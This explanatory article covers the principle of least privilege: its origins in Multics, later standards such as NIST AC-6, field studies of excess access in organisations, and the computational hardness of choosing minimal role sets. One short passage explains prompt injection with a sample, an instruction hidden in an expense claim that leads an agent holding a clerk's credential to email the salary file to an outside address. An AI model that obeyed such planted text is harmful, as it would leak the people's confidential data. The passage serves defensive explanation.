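# The least-privilege problem in information security, and why AI agents that read at scale make it harder

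## What is the principle of least privilege, and where did it come from?

The principle of least privilege is the information security rule that every person and program should have only the access their job requires. A payroll clerk can open the salary file but not the customer database, and a backup program can read files but not change them. The name dates from 1973, and few people oppose the idea. The textbook author Richard Smith (2012) found the principle in almost all of the 12 recent information security textbooks he reviewed. Yet most organisations fall well short of it, and they are now giving access to AI systems that can read far more than any employee could.

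### Principals, resources and permissions

A *principal* is a person, program or agent that receives permissions from a system and is accountable for their use. This definition follows Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, though the word was already in common use. A *resource* is anything that needs protecting, such as a file, a mailbox or a database. A *permission* is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, so reading a file and changing it require separate permissions.

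With a row for each principal and a column for each resource, all the permissions in a system fit into one table, the *access matrix*. In an invented firm with three principals and three files it might look like this:

| | Salary file | Customer list | Expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | read, write | none | read |
| Sales manager | read | read, write | none |
| Backup program | read | read | read |

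Suppose the sales manager's job is to look after customers and check her team's expenses. She can open the salary file, which she doesn't need, but not the expense claims, which she does. Holding permissions that the job does not require is called *over-entitlement*, and lacking permissions that it does require is called *under-entitlement*. If G is the set of permissions a principal holds and N is the set its job requires, then over-entitlement is G ∖ N (everything in G that is not in N) and under-entitlement is N ∖ G. Least privilege requires G = N for every principal.

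The computer stores G, so an administrator can look it up. Much of the difficulty with the principle arises because N depends on the work somebody does, which the matrix doesn't record.

Users also tend to notice too little access sooner than too much. When the sales manager tries to open the expense claims, the system refuses and she complains the same morning. Her access to the salary file causes no trouble until somebody misuses it, and she may never learn that she has it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same observation about faulty protection mechanisms. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access explicitly tends to keep people out, which they soon notice, while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let people in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. They therefore advised designers to start from no access and add permissions one at a time, a principle they called fail-safe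 defaults.

For a firm with 1,000 principals and a million files, the full matrix would have a billion cells, most of them empty, so systems store it by column or by row instead.

An *access control list* is a column, stored with the resource, that names every principal that may use that resource and how. The list for the salary file above would have three entries: the clerk (read, write), the sales manager (read) and the backup program (read). When a request comes in, the system looks for the requester's name on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a shop assistant checking a list of customers who may buy on credit.

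A *capability* is an unforgeable ticket for one resource, held by the principal. All the tickets a principal holds make up that principal's row. A capability works like a key, which opens its lock no matter who turns it.

With a list, an administrator can easily see who may read the salary file and can shut someone out by deleting a name, but finding everything the sales manager can reach means searching the list of every file in the firm. Capabilities reverse this. A principal's row is all in one place and checking a ticket is fast, but the guard has no record of how the holder got the ticket, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this can make accountability hard to pin down. They found that most real systems combined the two, with a list at the point where people log in and temporary tickets underneath. Lists make least privilege harder to check, because seeing whether a principal has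 too much access requires its whole row, and a system built on lists stores columns.

### The same terms for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools and credentials that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is close to this one: at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools for a range of discretionary actions. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NSA the National Security Agency and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They write "SI agents", for super intelligence, which has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.)

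A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder exercise permissions. An agent can have its own credential, and so its own row in the matrix, or it can use the credential of the person it serves. In the second case, it can do whatever that person's row allows, and the system's logs may record the agent's actions under the person's name.

An agent's *context* is the text available to the model while it works, including everything it has read in the session. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, an expense claim might contain a line telling the reader to send the salary file to an outside address. A clerk would find this odd, but an agent with the clerk's credential and an email tool might do it. The matrix above would not stop the agent, because the clerk is allowed to read both files.

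### A note to colleagues in February 1973

The principle took shape at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the group that built Multics. Multics was a time-sharing system that let many people use one computer at once and store their files on it, so its designers had to think early about who could access what. By 1973 the group wanted a version that an outsider could check thoroughly enough to certify as secure.

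Jerome Saltzer proposed a principle to help with this in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a two-page working note dated 14 February 1973. He credited the idea to "David J. Edwards" of the NSA, formerly of Project MAC, the MIT laboratory where Multics was being developed. He probably meant Daniel J. Edwards, a long-serving computer security researcher at the agency. In *Oral history interview with Daniel J. Edwards* (2013), Edwards discussed another of his ideas, the Trojan horse, a term he introduced to computer security for malicious code hidden inside a seemingly harmless program. A Trojan horse works with the permissions of whoever runs it, so least privilege reduces the damage it can do.

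In the February note, the principle applied only to programs. "Every program" was to have the least privilege it needed to do its job. Saltzer saw this as a step beyond ordinary good engineering. Designers already knew to remove unnecessary connections between the parts of a complex system. Under the new principle, they also had to make such connections impossible, because an auditor has to check every path by which one part could affect another, whether or not any program ever uses it.

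He tested the idea on Multics. The system arranged its programs in rings of privilege, with the most powerful in ring zero. The command processor, which interprets what users type, ran outside ring zero because it did not need ring-zero privileges. Anyone certifying the traffic controller, a ring-zero component, could therefore ignore the command processor, since the command processor could not write to the controller's central table.

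The problem was worse inside ring zero. A program written in PL/I could normally reach only the variables it declared, but if those included pointers (variables that contain memory addresses), it could reach any data in ring zero. To certify the traffic controller, an auditor would therefore have to read every ring-zero program that used pointers and show that none of them could access the table. Saltzer concluded that unnecessary pointers violated the principle. He added that forbidding them would not be enough by itself, and that the language, not the hardware, imposed this limit on programmers.

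He had so far found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with the system's purpose or with other design principles. He thought most violations came from "short-term programming convenience" or from places where no other goal or principle had offered guidance.

This finding concerns only one system, and one of the system's designers reported it in an informal note, asking readers not to cite the note. It also concerns programs, which are the favourable case. An engineer can, at least in principle, find N by reading a program's code and listing the data it touches, and the program takes on no new duties until someone rewrites it.

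### How the principle came to cover people

A month later, the wording had changed in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), a draft dated 15 March. The sixth of its nine design principles applied least privilege to "every program and every privileged user of the system". The draft does not define a privileged user, but the term most naturally refers to operators and administrators, who have powers over the machine that ordinary users lack. The article published under the same title the following year (Saltzer, 1974) cut the nine principles to five but kept least privilege with the new wording.

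In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder dropped the word "privileged" from the principle. Under their version, which has been the standard one since, "every program and every user of the system" should operate with the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job. They also made a smaller change, from the least "amount" of privilege to the least "set" of privileges. They explained neither change, but the second makes sense once the principle covers everybody. An amount works when levels of privilege can be ranked, as in the Multics rings, where each ring inward has more power than the last. A payroll clerk and a sales manager can't be ranked this way because each can do things the other cannot, so their privileges have to be described as sets.

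The first change made the task much larger. Applying the principle to a few operators is manageable, but applying it to everyone with an account means filling in the whole matrix. The task also became different in kind, because an engineer can read a program to see what access it needs but cannot do the same with a person. People's duties are loosely defined and shift from week to week. People also cover for colleagues, and they often cannot say which documents they need until they have looked at a few. Whoever sets their permissions therefore has to predict what their work will require.

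Saltzer and Schroeder dealt with one part of this, that a single person does several jobs. They proposed giving that person several principals. Someone responsible for very valuable information could log in for unrelated work under a different identity that had no access to the valuable files, so a slip could not damage them. This limits *standing access*, the permissions a principal keeps even when it isn't using them.

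Multics had mechanisms of this sort. As Saltzer described it, every user's identifier had three parts: a personal name, a project and a compartment. Jones, working on the inventory project in compartment a, was `Jones.Inventory.a`. If he belonged to several projects, he had to choose one at the start of each session. The compartments were for borrowed software. Jones could restrict his private files to himself in compartment a, then use compartment b to run a program he had not inspected, and the program could not reach those files. Compartments were not yet fully in place in 1973.

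The same scheme shows how over-entitlement can arise even when people are careful. An entry on an access control list could contain an asterisk for "anyone", so `*.Inventory.*` opened a file to the entire inventory project. Saltzer presented this as a way to grant access to groups whose members the grantor might not all know and whose membership might change. It saves typing, but it departs from the principle by basing access on project membership rather than need. Each person who joins the project later gets the file without anyone considering whether they should have it.

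The owner of a file could make an exception by putting a line denying access to Smith above the line admitting the rest of the project. Within a year or so of the February note, Saltzer conceded in a footnote to one of the system's own documents that this broke his rule that protection should rest on permission and not on exclusion. The designers had allowed it because the alternative, listing every member of the project except Smith, was clumsy. Most people would find that reason sensible, but it put convenience ahead of a protection principle.

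Saltzer did not want a central administrator to make all these access decisions, because the administrator would become a bottleneck and drive users into habits that bypassed the controls. Multics let users decide who could access their own files, with central control available as an option. These users know the files, but they don't always know what a colleague's job requires.

### What the principle was supposed to achieve

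Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. A backup program with read-only access to the salary file cannot corrupt it, even if the program has a serious bug.

They also expected the principle to reduce the number of ways privileged programs could interact, making unintended or improper uses of privilege less likely. For example, fifty programs that can all write to one another's data have 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible one-way interactions. Separating them into five groups of ten, with no interaction between groups, leaves 5 × 10 × 9 = 450. They compared such barriers to firewalls, and argued that if a system has a mechanism for building them, designers can use least privilege to decide where they should go.

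Finally, least privilege makes possible misuse easier to investigate, because an auditor has to examine only the programs that hold the privilege in question. For example, if a salary is wrong and only three of forty programs can change the salary file, the auditor has to read only those three.

These reasons are mostly about limiting the damage from mistakes and making systems checkable, rather than about secrecy. In the February note, too, the worry was that one program might overwrite another's table. The benefit of withholding a permission is easier to see for writing than for reading, because a bad write does visible damage in a specific place, while reading leaves the file unchanged.

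The concern with reading comes from the military rule of *need-to-know*. Under that rule, a person cleared to see secret material may see a particular item only if they need it for an assigned duty. The 1974 article and the 1975 tutorial both call need-to-know an example of least privilege, and it matches fairly exactly the principle applied to learning something. Saltzer noted that a need-to-know list in Multics was an access control list that named individuals and mostly left the project and compartment open.

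A need-to-know decision traditionally leaves room for judgement, because a person hears the request and asks what it is for. An access control list is set in advance, and the system then checks only whether a name is on it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a middle course called a "prescript", a term that has since dropped out of use. It is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, meant to introduce "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access" and so discourage abuse. They also treated control over information after its release, which people attempt with a "Top Secret" stamp on paper documents, as a further problem that few computer systems had tackled.

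### Psychological acceptability

The 1975 list contained eight principles, and the one that bears most directly on least privilege is *psychological acceptability*. It requires an interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection mechanisms correctly, and mechanisms that match users' own picture of what they want to protect. Users who have to translate that picture into a very different language will make errors. In the March 1973 draft, Saltzer had based the point on experience with earlier systems, which had produced many examples of users ignoring or bypassing protection for convenience.

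The two principles are in tension because the closer G comes to N, the more separate permissions somebody has to set, understand and keep up to date. With each one, they may make a mistake or give up and grant everything.

In Multics, each directory had a default access control list so that users did not have to write a list for every new file. An early version treated this default as a shared appendix to the list of every file in the directory, so one change to it applied to all of them. The effect could differ from file to file depending on what else was on each list, and users made frequent mistakes. The designers changed the system to copy the default list to each new file when it was created, so later changes to the default did not affect existing files. Saltzer described this design as less flexible but easier to understand, and thought the tradeoff was good because users must be able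 to see the consequences of what they do. The drawback is that a file keeps the default from the day it was created unless someone edits its list.

Four decades later, Smith counted least privilege among the five of the eight principles that still thrived, often in the original phrasing. But he judged psychological acceptability to be "honored more in breach than observance". He wrote that the file-permission screens of 2012 gave only rudimentary control, and that it took sophisticated knowledge to predict how changing a setting would affect a particular user. If he is right, the profession kept demanding precise permissions but neglected the ease of use that ordinary people need to set them. Saltzer and Schroeder had thought of all eight principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, so a violation was a reason to look at a design again.

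### From advice to official requirement

Official standards turned the warning into an instruction. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which engineers call the Orange Book, set out what a computer system had to do to earn each of its security ratings. It replaced a first version from August 1983. Edwards, the NSA researcher, was one of the main people behind it.

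The Orange Book's glossary defines least privilege as giving each "subject", which can be a person, process or device, the "most restrictive set of privileges" (or the lowest clearance) it needs for its authorised tasks. The stated benefit is again limiting damage from accident and error, to which the Department of Defense added unauthorised use.

The Orange Book's glossary defined least privilege for everybody, but in practice its binding requirements came close to the March 1973 wording, which covered programs and privileged users. The ratings rose from C1 through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, and the section on system architecture first required least privilege at B2. Designers had to apply it to the modules of the "trusted computing base", the hardware and software that enforce security. The few rules about people concerned administrators. A B2 system had to separate the functions of operator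 and administrator, and a B3 system had to limit the security administrator's role to its essential functions.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies draw on. Under control AC-6, least privilege, organisations should allow users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the authorised access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". NIST revised parts of the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change AC-6.

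Ten enhancements to AC-6 add detail. Administrators should use an ordinary account for ordinary work, and organisations should log the use of privileged functions. Organisations should also regularly review whether people still need their privileges and remove those that nobody can justify, since NIST recognises that needs change as missions, technologies and threats do. Each organisation chooses how often to review and which roles to include. The catalogue offers no method for working out which access a task requires. An auditor can confirm that a review took place far more easily than that it reached the right answer, and field evidence suggests that reviews often reach the wrong one.

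AC-6 predates today's AI agents, but its phrase about processes acting on behalf of users covers them. One enhancement that fits them closely lets an organisation name software that must not run with higher privileges than the person using it. NIST explains that the person may otherwise indirectly gain more privileges than they were assigned. An agent that can read every file in a firm and answers questions from any employee would be a clear example of this risk.

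NIST is developing more specific guidance through a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which is meant to adapt the catalogue to AI, with separate versions proposed for single agents and for groups of agents working together. On 20 October 2026, the project's page had an outline for predictive AI but none for agents. For now, an organisation that wants to apply AC-6 to an agent has only the general wording, and must decide for itself what the agent's "assigned organizational tasks" are and which files they require.

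## Why do organisations give people more access than they need?

Organisations have had the same difficulty with their own staff for decades, and a few research teams have gone inside companies to see how they handle it. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Sean Smith and colleagues, 2007) described a Dartmouth College team's visits to US retail and investment banks, including three weeks in the security group of one investment bank. *Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013) reported on 52 people at four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and called current practice "dysfunctional at best".

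Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators at two universities and three non-profit organisations for *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009). Most of them managed access to doors rather than files, though with similar software. Bartsch and Sasse interviewed 118 employees of a European multinational for *How Users Bypass Access Control* (2012). The interviews were about security rules in general, and 75 of the employees brought up problems with access. Steffen Bartsch's doctoral thesis, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (2012), gives a fuller account of the study.

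These studies are better at showing how excess access arises than how common it is. Bauer and colleagues sampled no for-profit companies, and Bartsch warned that his interviewees had partly selected themselves, so his counts are not representative. Banks also reorganise unusually often. Still, people in banks, universities and a multinational gave similar explanations, so the causes are probably not specific to one industry.

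### Copying a colleague's permissions

The large investment banks had thousands of information systems and millions of separate permissions, so a manager could not simply list what a new employee would need. Sinclair and colleagues found that managers often asked IT to give the new employee the same permissions as whoever in the department had the most.

Copying a colleague's permissions to a newcomer makes sense for a busy manager. The colleague can do a similar job with his permissions, so they probably include everything the newcomer needs. Neither he nor the manager has time to work out which ones he really uses. But the newcomer also gets the permissions he doesn't need. If he needs 40 permissions and holds 100, she starts with 60 surplus ones. If she later moves to another department and keeps them all, her list may be the longest there, and the next newcomer will get a copy of it.

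The people who approve access requests often have little information to base their decisions on. Bartsch counted 17 mentions of approvals that nobody had properly thought through. One interviewee asked, "did somebody actually sit there and think 'Do you need this access?'" In one group, whoever was best with computers approved the requests. Refusing a request could also be unpleasant, because colleagues thought the approver was being difficult.

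Even an approver who knows exactly what someone needs may have no way to grant only that. In *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compared this to giving someone a whole filing cabinet because picking out the right files is too much work. In 2007, an employee of the UK tax authority had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records from a database on children. The employee instead copied the entire database, with 25 million people in it, onto discs because that was easier, and the discs were lost in the mail.

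Finer control also creates work for whoever maintains it. Ralf (a pseudonym), a network administrator interviewed by Bauer and colleagues, gave each user a private folder and each project a shared one. When two people on a project wanted a folder that the others couldn't see, he would set one up once, but warned them that he didn't want to do it five times, because exceptions are hard to manage and easy to forget. Four of the administrators interviewed tried to ban exceptions altogether, and one way to avoid an exception is to let the whole group see the file.

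### Access that outlasts the job

When someone at the banks changed jobs, IT staff added the access the new job required but seldom removed the old access. They joked that they could trace a person's career by looking at their permissions. Job changes and reorganisations were frequent. In one business group of 3,000 people, Sinclair and colleagues recorded 1,000 changes to the organisational structure in a few months. In another group, 158 people changed positions within a few weeks.

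Administrators need to know that someone has moved or left before removing their access. Six of the 13 administrators in Bauer and colleagues' study described cases in which nobody had told them. One administrator, Ralf, tried to close accounts as soon as people left, but departments complained because they wanted to give the old accounts to replacements.

Keeping old access can also look helpful. Sinclair and colleagues gave the example of an accounts clerk who is promoted but keeps the ability to write cheques so that he can help at busy times. If his new job lets him edit and delete cheque records, he can pay himself and erase the evidence. Bankers call this a *toxic combination*, meaning a set of permissions that together let someone break, or appear to break, the law or the firm's rules.

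A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can easily miss a toxic combination, because each permission may be justified on its own. Checking pairs takes far more work. Someone with 200 permissions has 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2), and some dangerous combinations involve three or more permissions. Bauer and colleagues cited the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. A trader there had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and had kept access rights from the old job.

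The best-known figure on accumulated access is weaker evidence than it looks. Sinclair and colleagues wrote that people at the banks had cited examples in which 50–90% of those with access to a particular data store also had access to information they no longer needed. People probably cited these examples because they were striking. Later retellings turned the figure into a general finding. Schneier gave it as an estimate that 50–90% of employees in large organisations have too much access, and Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* presented it as the result of a study of one investment bank.

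Newer figures from organisations can have similar problems. According to TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise*, the software company CloudEagle.ai surveyed 1,000 chief information officers and chief information security officers and reported that half of employees had excessive privileges. The executives could answer accurately only if they knew what their employees needed, and the field studies suggest they usually don't. Logs from cloud systems give more reliable numbers, at least for permissions that nobody uses.

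### Too many people in charge

In a traditional hierarchy, everyone has one boss, who can say what access they need. Many banks had instead become *matrix organisations*, in which an employee reports to several managers for different projects. It was often unclear who owned a file and who should approve or end access to it. Sinclair and colleagues wrote that when no manager could credibly decide, IT tended to give people whatever they asked for.

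Even with clear lines of authority, the person who knows what access someone should have is often not the person who can change it. Bauer and colleagues called these two people the policy maker and the policy implementer. A head of department might know that a student has left the lab but be unable to see who can still open the door, while the administrator who can see that list doesn't know the student has left.

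One administrator, David, tried to close this gap by sending every policy maker a monthly list of who had access to what. The lists may have achieved little, since two other interviewees who regularly received such lists checked them only once or twice a year.

Several administrators may also change the same set of permissions. Eleven of the 13 administrators had at least one colleague with similar powers, which made it hard for any of them to keep track of the current permissions. All four who discussed giving two groups control of the same resource thought it was a bad idea, partly because they might be blamed for someone else's change. Henry, who ran a university's swipe-card system, allowed only one group to control each door.

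### What happens when people have too little access

Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to notice being wrongly denied access much sooner than being wrongly given it. The multinational's employees fit this pattern, with Bartsch counting 40 mentions of rules that were too restrictive, many of them about blocked websites, and 16 of people having more access than they needed. An organisation that responds to complaints will therefore tend to add access.

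The formal way to get more access was often slow. Interviewees complained about the effort of making a request (15 mentions) and the wait for the change to take effect (14), which one said could take months. So they worked around the rules (58 mentions), most often by sharing passwords (21), then by sending a file by email or on a disc instead of changing who could open it (12). Most said they generally complied with the rules and felt uneasy when they didn't.

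Sharing passwords makes excess access worse. Suppose a newcomer who lacks one permission borrows the password of a colleague who has 100. She can now use all 100, and the system records everything she does under his name. The organisation meant to withhold one permission but has given her far more access than she asked for, with no record that she has it.

The company had two systems for sharing documents, so Bartsch could compare ways of handling access requests. For shared folders, an employee filled in a form, which both a line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. For Microsoft SharePoint sites, the employee clicked a link that emailed whoever ran the site, and that person decided. The table shows how many times interviewees mentioned problems with each system, including the effects of those problems.

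| | Poor decisions about access | Poor procedures for changing access |
|---|---|---|
| Shared folders (central approval) | 9 | 59 |
| SharePoint sites (local approval) | 23 | 29 |

Local approval seems to have been faster, but approvers were often untrained or lacked the authority. Central approval led to fewer complaints about decisions but many more about delay. The numbers come from one company and aren't adjusted for how much people used each system, so they are only suggestive. They are consistent with the idea that local staff know most about who needs access and central staff know most about security.

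### A review that removed too much

The Dartmouth team was at the investment bank while the bank was finishing a large review of permissions. The review covered every application relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting, and was meant to leave each employee with neither too much access nor too little. Employees first reviewed their own permissions and could volunteer to give some up. Their managers then reviewed what was left.

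Employees gave up more access than the security staff had expected, cutting the number of applications they could use by 15%. Sinclair and colleagues thought some wanted to look good before their managers' review, and that the company's culture encouraged people to act in the firm's interest. By the end, the review had reduced most employees' active permissions by 30–50%.

Many employees then found that they lacked access they needed. Some had not recognised a permission from its description, which could be unclear or missing. Others didn't know that the green button they clicked every day opened the application they had just given up. Some applications also had hidden dependencies, so important work in one required access to another. These employees had good reason to choose carefully and knew their own jobs better than an administrator would, but they didn't know which permissions those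 jobs depended on.

The bank could not say how much safer the review had made it, either. As one member of staff pointed out, removing twice as many permissions from Alice as from Bob does not necessarily reduce Alice's risk by twice as much. The result was also soon out of date, because the reviewers had worked from a snapshot of the organisation that they updated only a few times. Keeping up with every change would have left no time for the review.

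Several banks hoped to make the task easier with *roles*, named bundles of permissions for people who do similar work. One large retail bank spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications. A team at another firm estimated that its existing applications would produce far more simple roles than the firm had employees. Software could propose roles by grouping people with similar permissions, but if most of a department has the same unnecessary permission, the software may well include it in the role. Finding the smallest sufficient set of roles can also be computationally hard.

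### Is there a correct set of permissions?

In *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, Sinclair and Smith argued that security researchers often assume that a correct set of permissions exists for an organisation, that the organisation once identified it and put it in place, and that it has stayed correct since. People they spoke to in industry said none of this held in practice.

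Least privilege also relies on other assumptions. One is that people can write down the correct permissions, recognise them in a review, and decide in advance who may do what. Another is that supervisors know what their staff need and that those needs change slowly. Least privilege also relies on central control of an organisation shaped like a tree, with one boss for each employee, and on well-meaning staff following the rules. The last assumption is that too much access is worse than too little.

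The most basic of these assumptions is that a correct set of permissions exists. Sinclair and Smith described an oil refinery whose security rules required a password on the control room door. Staff had written the password on the door, because in a fire anyone nearby might have to go in and turn things off. A passing worker's job requires access to the control room only during a fire. The required set, N, therefore changes when a fire starts, and any fixed set of permissions will be wrong either during a fire or on a normal day.

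Jerry, who managed a university laboratory full of expensive equipment, had a similar problem. Only a few staff could normally enter, but in an emergency he trusted many more people to go in and shut things down. He told Bauer and colleagues that he wanted access that worked only in emergencies and warned him immediately when someone used it. A correct policy for the lab may well exist, but it would have to depend on what is happening, and his system could store only a list of names.

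Other cases depend on judgement that is hard to write into a rule. A clinician told Sinclair and Smith that to get a second opinion on a difficult case, she had to paste medical images into PowerPoint and email them to a colleague outside the hospital. This broke the rules, but she had no other efficient way to share them. Whether she should share a particular image depends on the patient, the colleague and how urgent the case is.

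### Is too much access worse than too little?

Several medical institutions let every clinician who logged in see any patient's data, because working out who needed which record was too complex and a wrong refusal could lead to a patient's death. A power company's control room had no individual access restrictions either, because logging in could take too long in an emergency.

An organisation can decide whether to grant a permission by comparing the expected harm from withholding it with the expected harm from granting it. Let p be the chance that someone will need the permission, c the harm from refusing it then, q the chance that they will misuse it if they have it, and h the harm from misuse. Withholding the permission makes sense if q × h is greater than p × c. In an emergency department, c can be so large that even a small p justifies access. For a retail purchase order that can wait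 until tomorrow, c is close to zero.

This calculation treats each permission separately, which makes broad access look safer than it is. A clinician might need any one record in an emergency, but access to all of them lets a dishonest clinician read thousands. Sinclair and Smith mentioned hospital employees who looked up celebrities' medical records. They believed that excess access was common and a significant source of insider threat, but they doubted whether organisations could achieve least privilege and had concerns about the burden of trying.

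Evidence from attacks supports restricting access in some cases. Bauer and colleagues cited a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access at the time. Someone who has left has no job there that requires access, so p is zero and there is nothing to weigh against the risk. The evidence is less clear for current employees, because an attacker may have used only the permissions the job required.

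### Giving people more freedom and checking afterwards

In *Laissez-faire File Sharing*, Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues (2009) concluded that organisations should stop trying to decide everything centrally. They compared central access control to a planned economy, borrowing the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people on the spot have knowledge a central planner lacks and are the first to notice when things change. In their proposal, whoever creates a file decides who can use it, including people outside the organisation. The system has to be reliable and easy to use, and show who has access and who changed what.

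Employees already share files outside the official system by emailing them. In one survey of 56 people at an industrial research laboratory, 55 said email was their most frequent method of sharing files. Once a file leaves the official system, the organisation can no longer back it up or see who has opened it. A more permissive official system might therefore give the organisation more control than a strict one that people avoid.

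Laissez-faire sharing need not let more people see each file, because an owner who can add someone with one click can start with a file that nobody else can open. To make this possible, Johnson and colleagues built an extension to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user emailed a link to a file, the extension checked whether the recipients could open it and, if not, offered to give them access. On many Windows systems it could not grant access reliably, because a second layer of permissions, which the user might not be able to see, could still block the recipient. Bauer and colleagues described an earlier experiment that offers some support for the idea. People who could easily change access to their own resources set tighter rules than they did with physical keys.

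A separate proposal is to let employees raise their own access above a basic level without waiting for approval. The firm later audits some of these decisions and penalises anyone who abused the privilege. M. Eric Johnson, who took part in the bank study, developed the idea with Xia Zhao. In *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (2010), they used game theory to study how such a scheme could work. Schneier reported that Intel issued "speeding tickets" to people who broke its access rules.

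If an employee would gain b from misusing information, has a chance a of getting caught, and would then face a penalty f, the penalty deters them when a × f is greater than b. If audits catch one abuse in twenty, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the gain. Such a penalty may be realistic for someone who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity and could lose their job, but it is less realistic for someone who is about to leave for a competitor with the client list, or for an outsider who has stolen an employee's password.

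Audit also works much better for changes than for reading. Schneier (2009), in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, offered Wikipedia as the ultimate example of open access with checks afterwards. Wikipedia's editors can undo a bad edit, but nobody can make a person forget what they have read. One of Schneier's readers made this objection in the comments, adding that a janitor might be out of the country with the data before the audit caught it. Johnson and Zhao accepted that letting employees raise their own access makes loss or abuse more likely, and according to the Tuck School of Business, they advised firms not to use the scheme for their most sensitive information. Somebody still has to decide in advance who needs to see that information.

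## Can the smallest sufficient set of permissions be computed?

Software might be able to choose permissions where people struggle to, but how well this works depends on what it has to calculate. Choosing roles for someone whose needs are already clear can be very slow in the worst case, but there are good shortcuts. Predicting how permissions will spread from one person to another is impossible in general, though possible in some restricted systems. The biggest practical obstacle is working out which permissions a job will need before anyone has done it.

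### Choosing roles for known needs

An administrator who knew N, the set of permissions a job requires, and could grant permissions one at a time would have nothing to calculate. She would simply grant N. The difficulty arises because organisations bundle permissions into roles to save work. Suppose a task needs permissions a, b and c, and an invented firm has three roles:

| Role | Permissions |
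|---|---|
| Clerk | a, b |
| Analyst | b, c, d |
| Auditor | c, e, f |

Only the clerk role contains a, so the employee must have that role. She still lacks c, which comes with d in the analyst role and with e and f in the auditor role. Even the best combination, clerk plus analyst, gives her one excess permission.

Three roles have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, but 60 roles have 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would take more than 36 years to finish.

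Chen and Crampton (2009), in *Set Covering Problems in Role-Based Access Control*, showed that a computer can quickly check whether an exact fit exists. It takes every role that contains nothing outside N and checks whether together they supply all of N. In the example, only the clerk role qualifies, and it lacks c, so there is no exact fit. The same method finds the largest set of permissions the employee can have with no excess, which here is a and b, but this leaves her unable to do the job. Chen and Crampton proved that finding the smallest set that lets her do it is *NP-hard*.

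Loosely, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many famous ones that researchers have failed for decades to solve quickly. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking every combination of roles is not fast, because each added role doubles the number of combinations. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

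Chen and Crampton start their proof from the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible, which was already known to be hard. They turn each set into a role and give each role one permission that the employee doesn't need and no other role has. Each role the employee receives then adds exactly one excess permission, so minimising the excess means using the fewest roles, which is the original problem.

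Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar (2021) showed in *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis* that the problem stays hard even when no role has more than three permissions. They also found that, with no limit on the number of roles and no rules against combining them, the problem is easier when few roles contain permissions outside N. The employee can have every role that contains nothing outside N, so the computer only has to try combinations of the others. If 10 of the 60 roles contain any excess, that leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But they thought it unlikely that every version of the problem found in practice could be solved reasonably quickly.

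### Near-optimal answers

NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, but an organisation may accept a good answer in a typical case. A *greedy* method adds one role at a time, always picking the one that provides the largest number of needed permissions for the least excess.

Chen and Crampton suggested refining this method to count only excess permissions that the employee doesn't already have. Suppose a task needs permissions a and b, and the roles are {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. If the method picks {a, c} first, it will then choose {b, c}, which adds no further excess, over {b, d}, which adds d. They had not yet tested how close their method came to the best answer.

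Huang, Shang and colleagues (2013), in *Handling least privilege problem and role mining in RBAC*, tested several greedy methods for assigning roles with the least privilege in role-based access control (RBAC). They reported that the results were "almost optimal" and that the methods were much faster than an exact search, but good results on test cases don't guarantee the same for every firm's roles. Another option is to translate the problem into a large logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. *Mining Domain-Based Policies* (2023) cites earlier work in which this was effective.

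The set with the fewest excess permissions may also not be the safest. *Quantitative Analysis and Enforcement of the Principle of Least Privilege* (Lai and Zhang, 2006) gives each permission a weight, so that deleting a record can count for more than reading one. It scores a set of roles that covers the whole task by dividing the weight of the needed permissions by the weight of all the permissions granted. If every permission in the first example weighs 1, clerk plus analyst scores 3/4 = 0.75 and clerk plus auditor scores 3/5 = 0.6. But if e and f only allow reading harmless files and weigh 0.25 each, clerk plus auditor scores 3/3.5 ≈ 0.86 and becomes the better choice, despite having two excess permissions. The software can't choose the weights, so somebody has to judge how dangerous each permission is.

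### Designing the roles themselves

An organisation can also use software to propose the roles, which is called *role mining*. If 100 clerks each hold the same 40 permissions, an administrator has 4,000 separate grants to maintain. With one role, she maintains 140 entries, 40 for the role's permissions and 100 for the clerks assigned to it.
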